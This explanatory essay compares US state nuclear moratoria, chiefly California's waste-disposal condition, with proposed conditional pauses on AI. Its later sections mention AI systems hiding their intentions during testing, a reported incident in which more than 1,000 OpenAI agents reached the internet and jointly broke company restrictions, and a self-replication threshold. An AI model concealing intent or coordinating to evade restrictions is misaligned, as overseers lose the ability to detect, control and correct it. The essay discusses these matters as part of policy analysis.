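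A companion provision, section 25524.25, required the Energy Commission to report by January 1978 on whether it could make its findings, so that it could advise lawmakers on exempting an existing proposal. The commission therefore made its first negative finding during a debate about whether to exempt Sundesert, and it recommended against an exemption. The state Senate voted 21 to 10 to grant one anyway, but an Assembly committee refused, citing the waste problem, and the project ended.

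Even at Sundesert, the moratorium was not the only obstacle. Critics disputed the need for the plant almost from the start and raised concerns about nearby faults. In December 1977 the Energy Commission gave preliminary approval to only half the project, with 49 conditions, according to a trade article of the time, *California's N-power fate turns on Sundesert outcome*. Utility spokesmen quoted there considered an exemption essential, so the moratorium seems to have killed the project in 1978. The company might not have finished the plant anyway, given how many other projects failed in the next few years.

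Running at 85 percent of capacity, the full 1,900-megawatt plant would have produced about 14 terawatt-hours a year. If that had replaced power from gas plants emitting 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, it would have avoided nearly 6 million tonnes a year, or half that for the smaller version. These rough figures assume that the plant was completed and worked well, and they leave out its cost, which may have been high.

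None of this evidence isolates the national effect of the moratoria. A good estimate would need to compare states with and without them while allowing for demand, costs and local opposition. Opposition is especially hard to allow for because it also produced the laws. Closures of older plants are not a useful measure either. Three California plants closed even though the state's moratorium did not require it. Humboldt Bay never restarted after 1976 because of earthquake risk and cost, voters closed Rancho Seco in 1989, and San Onofre shut down for repairs in 2012 and never reopened.

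California's moratorium may also have affected planning. Assemblymember Lisa Calderon, who wrote AB 2647, said that state agencies had left new reactors out of their 2021 models of a zero-carbon grid because of the moratorium. If so, the law discouraged the state from working out what it was giving up by restricting new reactors.

### Repeals, rewritings and exemptions

A moratorium can end when its condition is met, when legislators repeal it, or when they replace the condition with an easier one. Legislators can also keep the restriction but exempt some reactors. No state has yet reported that its waste condition was met. The table draws on the Department of Energy and on *Where states stand on nuclear* (Hartman, 2026), a review by an official of the Nuclear Energy Institute.

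| State | Year | What changed | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 2016 | Restriction removed after more than 30 years | Repeal |
| Kentucky | 2017 | Storage plan replaced permanent disposal | Rewriting |
| Montana | 2021 | Requirement for a statewide vote removed | Repeal |
| West Virginia | 2022 | Restriction removed | Repeal |
| Connecticut | 2022, 2025 | New reactors allowed at the one operating plant, then in towns that vote for them | Exemptions |
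| Illinois | 2023, 2026 | Reactors up to 300 megawatts allowed, then the size limit removed | Exemption, then repeal |
| Rhode Island | 2025 | Utilities allowed to sign long-term contracts for nuclear power | Exemption |
| New Jersey | 2026 | Safe storage replaced permanent disposal | Rewriting |

Some of these labels are debatable. The Department of Energy counts Kentucky as a complete repeal, although the state kept a waste requirement. Hartman says Connecticut repealed its moratorium, but World Nuclear News' *Three US states pave way for new nuclear* calls the change partial. "Partial" fits better because a town must still agree. Hartman lists the Illinois change under 2025, when the legislature passed it, but the governor signed it in January 2026.

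New Jersey is the clearest example of a state rewriting its condition. Its coastal development law had required a disposal method approved by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a condition similar to California's. Nuclear News' *New Jersey moves on from de facto nuclear moratorium* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Governor Mikie Sherrill signed a bill that lets the state approve reactors "based on safe, [Nuclear Regulatory Commission]–compliant waste storage". Operating reactors must already store their fuel under federal rules, so the new test will probably stop very few plants that could get a federal licence.

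The state called the old standard outdated and impossible to meet, though "impossible" is too strong because the obstacle was a stalled federal programme. Sherrill argued mainly that the state needed more electricity to bring down prices. On this view, New Jersey decided that it could no longer wait for the disposal problem to be solved.

A better defence of the change is that storage had dealt with much of the practical problem, even though nobody had solved disposal. A federal study cited in *Pacific Gas* warned that full storage pools might force some reactors to close by the mid-1990s. Utilities instead moved older fuel into dry casks, and the closures did not happen. But the casks still cost money to maintain and guard, and opponents of new reactors in California argue that nobody can state the full cost of a plant while its waste has no final destination.

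### California's 2026 bill

Calderon's AB 2647, introduced in February 2026, would have given a broad exemption from California's moratorium to reactor designs that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had licensed since 2005. On 16 April, four days before its first committee hearing, the bill became a proposal for a study. Two earlier bills to amend the moratorium had failed, according to LegiScan's *CA AB65* (2023) and *CA AB305* (2025).

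The Committee to Bridge the Gap, which supports the moratorium, welcomed this as a defeat for the bill, according to Sierra Daily News' *Committee to Bridge the Gap Supports California Nuclear Moratorium*. But the study bill then passed its final Assembly vote 71 to 1, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September. The law leaves the moratorium in force but requires the Energy Commission to assess new reactors and recommend changes to the moratorium by 1 January 2028. Calderon said in the governor's announcement that it would give the state the information "to make a new choice".

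The debate has moved away from the original condition. Penn (2026) reported in *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power* that California lawmakers were now much less worried about spent fuel than about meeting their target of fully clean electricity by 2045.

### The part played by AI

Electricity demand from AI has added to the pressure. A Bloomberg report that Insurance Journal republished in March 2026 linked the California bill to both this demand and the state's climate goals. Rochelle Becker of the Alliance for Nuclear Responsibility, an opponent of new plants, said the state could meet its environmental goals without them but that "certain people" wanted the power for data centres. Hartman, from the industry's side, also attributes rising demand partly to data centres, along with manufacturing and the switch to electric power.

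AI's demand for electricity cannot have started the trend, because Wisconsin, Kentucky, Montana and West Virginia had all changed their laws, and Connecticut had made its first exemption, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Department of Energy says that governors and legislators cited climate and economic benefits. AI demand more plausibly influenced the changes of 2025 and 2026, though state officials also talked about household bills and clean energy.

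Lifting a moratorium may not produce much power for data centres soon, since the Bloomberg report put widespread use of new reactor designs at least a decade away. It also quoted Ralph Cavanagh, who had helped write California's brief in *Pacific Gas*, as saying that no utility in the state had "the slightest interest" in building more reactors. But Southern California Edison said at the time that all options should stay on the table, and by June it was supporting the study.

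## How the nuclear laws are used in arguments about pausing AI

*Resolved*, a 2026 brief for competitive debaters on whether the federal government should halt the building of large data centres, cites California's waste condition. It notes that the condition has gone unmet for decades and concludes that such a pause "can last a very long time". It applies this lesson to Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S.4214), introduced in March 2026. The bill's halt would end only after Congress passed a list of new laws. Congress is not close to passing them, so the brief describes the bill as something between a multi-year pause and a conditional ban.

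Other comparisons are looser. In the Washington Examiner's *We've seen the data center hysterics before* (2026), Alex Pfeiffer, a former aide to President Trump, likened opponents of data centres to the Clamshell Alliance, which campaigned against the Seabrook nuclear plant in New Hampshire in the 1970s. He argued that the campaigners failed to stop Seabrook but won in the long run, because utilities stopped ordering reactors. Suppliers and skilled workers left the industry, and when utilities tried to build reactors again at Vogtle, the project ran years late and billions of dollars over budget. Pfeiffer does not mention the state moratoria, and his timing is doubtful, because reactor orders had collapsed two years before the Alliance issued the declaration he quotes. But his point about lost skills holds whatever caused the collapse.

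People who think governments could stop AI have used the same history for the opposite purpose. They argue that someone in 1978 who learned that the United States would build almost no new reactors for decades might have expected a war or an economic collapse, but the economy kept growing and other technologies kept improving. They blame federal safety regulation for making reactors uneconomic, and their argument does not involve the state laws. Economic conditions also held reactors back, so the history is better evidence that a society can do without a new technology than that regulators can stop one.

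### Two arguments from the moratoria

Nobody quoted so far builds a full argument from the state laws, but their points fit together into two. The argument for a conditional AI pause is:

1. A legislature can halt new projects until someone solves a named problem.
2. The halt can last for as long as the problem does.
3. Society carries on in the meantime.

The argument against is:

1. California's condition has gone unmet for 50 years.
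2. Showing that advanced AI is safe is at least as hard as disposing of nuclear waste.
3. A conditional AI pause would therefore last indefinitely.

The first premise on each side is true. The others need more support.

Critics of an indefinite AI pause made a broader version of the second argument in 2023, without mentioning California. They argued that developers might be unable for decades to prove that any AI system was safe, because a dangerous one might hide its intentions even under close examination. They also argued that a halt would get harder to lift over time, because chips and better training methods would accumulate and developers could use them all at once when it ended. Lawmakers who foresaw the resulting jump in AI capabilities might keep extending the halt. One critic estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay advanced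 AI by more than ten years.

The critics' historical evidence is mixed. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany imposed a three-month nuclear moratorium that turned into a complete phase-out, though it had already legislated one in 2002. But scientists lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research within a few years, and the US government did the same with its 2014 pause on funding for experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

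### Pressure to build

The nuclear halts lasted through decades when few utilities wanted to build. When interest in reactors came back, at least eight states loosened or dropped their restrictions. AI companies are expanding fast, and *Resolved* puts planned capital spending by the largest data centre operators at $660 billion to $690 billion for 2026.

An AI halt probably could not last as long as the problem it is meant to address. California legislators refused to exempt Sundesert from the state's nuclear moratorium, but that was a single plant of disputed value. A halt that cost an industry hundreds of billions of dollars a year would come under far more pressure. That pressure also weakens the fear of an indefinite pause, because it makes a halt more likely to end early.

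Pfeiffer's worry about lost skills and the critics' worry about a sudden jump imply different speeds of progress after a pause. Progress will be slow if engineers and suppliers leave AI during the halt, and fast if chips and methods accumulate. The outcome would depend partly on what the law stopped. A ban on training alone would let companies keep buying chips to run existing models, while a ban on new data centres would also limit the stock of chips.

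### Substitutes and work abroad

California could do without new reactors because it could get equivalent electricity from other sources, such as gas or the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona. Existing reactors also kept running, and nuclear power has supplied about 19 percent of American electricity since the late 1980s, according to the Washington Examiner article. S.4214 would also leave existing data centres in operation, though their owners could not upgrade them. But the closest substitute for a more powerful American model is a more powerful foreign one, and using it would not avoid the danger that justified the halt.

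*Resolved* argues that a federal halt would move most data centres elsewhere, mainly to the Gulf states, where electricity costs about five or six cents per kilowatt-hour and a 5-gigawatt campus is planned in Abu Dhabi. The brief also gives reasons why some work would stay: distance slows a service's responses, some data must legally remain in the country, and relocating takes time and money.

The sponsors of S.4214 want to close this route with export controls. The bill would require the Commerce Department to block exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without laws comparable to those on the bill's list. The list includes measures on job losses, shared wealth and union labour that the United States itself has not passed, so probably no country would qualify at first. The export ban would hurt foreign projects that need American chips, but it would not stop Chinese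 developers from using Chinese ones.

People who think a halt could work reply that centres of innovation are hard to move and that only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. Both points are reasonable for the first few years. Over a longer period, a limit on computing power becomes weaker because the computing needed for a given result keeps getting cheaper, a problem that limits on reactors never had.

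Suppose a law made it ten times as expensive to train a certain model. The cost would have to halve about 3.3 times to cancel that increase. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, this takes about eight years. If better methods also halve the amount of computing needed every nine months, a rate that researchers once estimated for image recognition, it takes about two years. A halt would slow both trends by driving away money and talent, so these figures are closer to a worst case. But a law with a fixed threshold, such as the 20 megawatts in part of S.4214's definition of a data centre, would need regular tightening.

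### Who can solve the problem

Nuclear waste and AI are hard to certify for different reasons. Finland has licensed a waste repository, and politics did much to stall the American one, so California's 50-year wait is poor evidence of how long a scientific problem takes to solve. The critics' main concern about AI is scientific, because they doubt that anyone can reliably tell a safe model from one that behaves well because it is being tested. Solving that problem could take much less time than the repository programme has, or much more.

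AI developers have an advantage over utilities, which could not build a federal repository themselves. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the delay helped Anthropic move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues. The company will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

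A developer may well shift effort towards an exit condition that it can meet. But Anthropic's case is only weak evidence about the harder problem of hidden intentions, because security flaws are easier to count and fix, and Anthropic both set the condition and decides whether it has met it.

How hard a condition is to meet depends as much on its wording as on the science. Proposition 15 would have set a stricter waste test than the one California enacted. Similarly, an AI law that demanded proof of safety might never let anyone resume, while one that listed specific tests might let developers resume within months. The claim that AI safety is at least as hard to show as waste disposal is therefore true of only some possible conditions.

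### When a long halt is justified

Even if nobody can meet the condition for lifting a halt, the halt is not permanent, because the legislature can repeal it. A long halt may also be the right result. If developers could not show after 30 years that a system was controllable, the original reason for stopping would still apply.

The critics reply that each extra year of safety research adds less, while the lost medical and economic progress keeps growing. They add that enforcement gets harder as training gets cheaper. Any country that broke the halt could become very rich, so they expect that a halt of many decades would need something like a global police state. Their opponents answer that ordinary laws and professional norms have held back human cloning and other technologies for decades without one. That is a fair answer for a 50-year halt, but there is much less historical evidence about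 longer ones.

Much of this disagreement is about how likely a catastrophe is. The critics accepted that extreme measures would be justified if one were clearly imminent, but in 2023 they found the arguments abstract and detached from how real AI systems behave. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* cites a case made public in July 2026, in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The incident makes the concern about control harder to call abstract, though it does not show that a catastrophe is coming.

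### What the AI proposals would require

S.4214 would ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws on three subjects. The laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release. They would have to ensure that workers share in the economic gains, and include policies to prevent job losses. They would also have to prevent new data centres from raising electricity bills, harming the environment or receiving subsidies, and require local approval and union jobs. One of the laws would have to expressly end the moratorium.

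Congress would therefore set the condition, meet it and certify that it had been met. The list has little legal force, because a later Congress could repeal the moratorium by ordinary statute without passing any of it. This makes the bill more like Rhode Island's requirement of legislative approval than California's waste condition, and it weakens the parallel in *Resolved*. The practical result could still be similar to California's if Congress failed to agree on anything.

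The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which S.4214 quotes in its findings, is a public appeal, not a draft law. Its supporters include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and until the public strongly supports building it.

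*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a September 2026 bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban the development of superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

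The bill's permanent ban might cover so much that lifting its temporary pause would allow little. The sponsors define superintelligence to include systems that match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which could cover some current models. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to deceive humans or modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

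*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are large and that developers can build it safely. He proposes a legal waiting period before companies may use a much more capable new model to improve the next one. He recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 for itself, The Straits Times reported. He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

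The table applies the six questions used earlier for California's law and Proposition 15.

| Question | California, section 25524.2 | S.4214 | Statement on Superintelligence | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Amodei's proposed wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does it halt? | New fission plants, apart from four named reactors | Building and upgrading AI data centres | Development of superintelligence | Superintelligence permanently; other advanced AI development for a time | Use of a much stronger model to improve the next one |
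| What must someone show? | A federally approved, demonstrated disposal method | New laws on AI products, workers and data centres, with an express end to the halt | Scientific consensus on safety and control, and public support | For the pause, a working agency with rules and model reviews | Nothing; time has to pass |
| Who is the certifying body? | The Energy Commission, subject to the legislature's veto | Congress | None named | None named in the sponsors' summary; presumably the new agency | None needed to end the wait |
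| Who can bring the condition about? | The federal government | Congress and the president | Researchers, developers and the public | Congress and the president, then the agency | Nobody needs to |
| Is there a deadline? | No | No | No | None in the sponsors' summary | 60 to 90 days |
| Who can undo it without meeting the condition? | The legislature, Congress or the courts | Congress or the courts | Depends on the law that adopts it | Congress or the courts | Congress or the courts, if it becomes law |

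Three of the four AI proposals have an open-ended exit condition, as California's law does. The exception is Amodei's wait, which starts when a company trains a model much more capable than earlier ones and ends after a set period.

### Halts that start on a trigger

In the AI debate, a "conditional pause" often means one that begins only when a condition is met. A 2023 proposal would have let development continue until a model passed a danger threshold. One suggested threshold was completing, with 80 percent reliability, 80 percent of the subtasks needed to copy itself and survive on its own. The developer would then stop until it could show that the risk would not arise. The proposal sets conditions for both starting and ending a pause, while California's law took effect at once.

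Supporters of a conditional pause argued that a later halt would give safety researchers more capable models to study and would attract wider support, because nobody would have to give up something they were already doing. They accepted that a simple ban is easier to explain and harder to game, and that regulators might miss the moment when a model became dangerous. To address that last problem, they proposed setting the threshold low.

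A trigger works only if someone is willing to act on it. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders noted in September 2026 that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or delay development if their models advanced faster than their safeguards, and said none had taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. Anthropic has since delayed a training run and paused the general release of new frontier models, although it says no safety incident prompted the delay.

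Amodei's legislative plan also includes a trigger. According to Parekh's *AI* (2026), capability thresholds would block the training or deployment of models that lacked matching gains in safety and security. Government testers or licensed third parties could block both releases and internal training, so the trigger would no longer depend on the developer's judgment. As with any exit condition, though, proving that it had been met would be a problem.

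### Choices for drafters

California's legislature left "demonstrated" undefined. The Statement on Superintelligence is even vaguer, because it does not define a broad consensus or specify how to measure public support. A waiting period is much easier to check, but it can end before anyone knows whether the model is safe.

A pause may be too short to matter. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) dismissed Anthropic's 14 days as inadequate. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that once AI began to improve itself, it would need six more generations to reach the capabilities that worry him. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would total roughly 12 to 18 months, which is enough time for some research but not obviously enough to solve the control problem.

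The certifying body also has to exist and be able to act. The Sanders–Casar pause depends on an agency that Congress would have to fund and the president would have to staff. If they did neither, the pause would continue by default. A president who opposed the pause could instead appoint officials to issue weak rules quickly, because the condition in the sponsors' summary requires only that rules exist and includes no separate check on whether they work. Leaving the decision to companies is also a problem. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow.

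A deadline pushes lawmakers to decide, but the drafter must still choose what happens if they don't. The moratorium could expire automatically, which favours developers, or renew automatically, which favours the halt. A milder option is to schedule a review of whether the condition still makes sense. California has only now ordered one, for 2028. S.4214 requires the Energy Department to report quarterly on matters such as water, energy, emissions and jobs at each data centre. Congress would not learn from these reports whether AI had become safer or whether the moratorium's condition was closer to being met.

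Finally, drafters decide whether the companies under the halt can do anything to end it. If they can, they have a reason to invest in safety, but also to aim at passing the test instead of removing the danger. Independent testing would reduce that problem but not eliminate it. Under S.4214, a company that learned how to control advanced AI still could not build a data centre. It could only lobby for the laws on the list or for repeal. States have eased their nuclear restrictions only by changing the law, so companies seem more likely to seek repeal.
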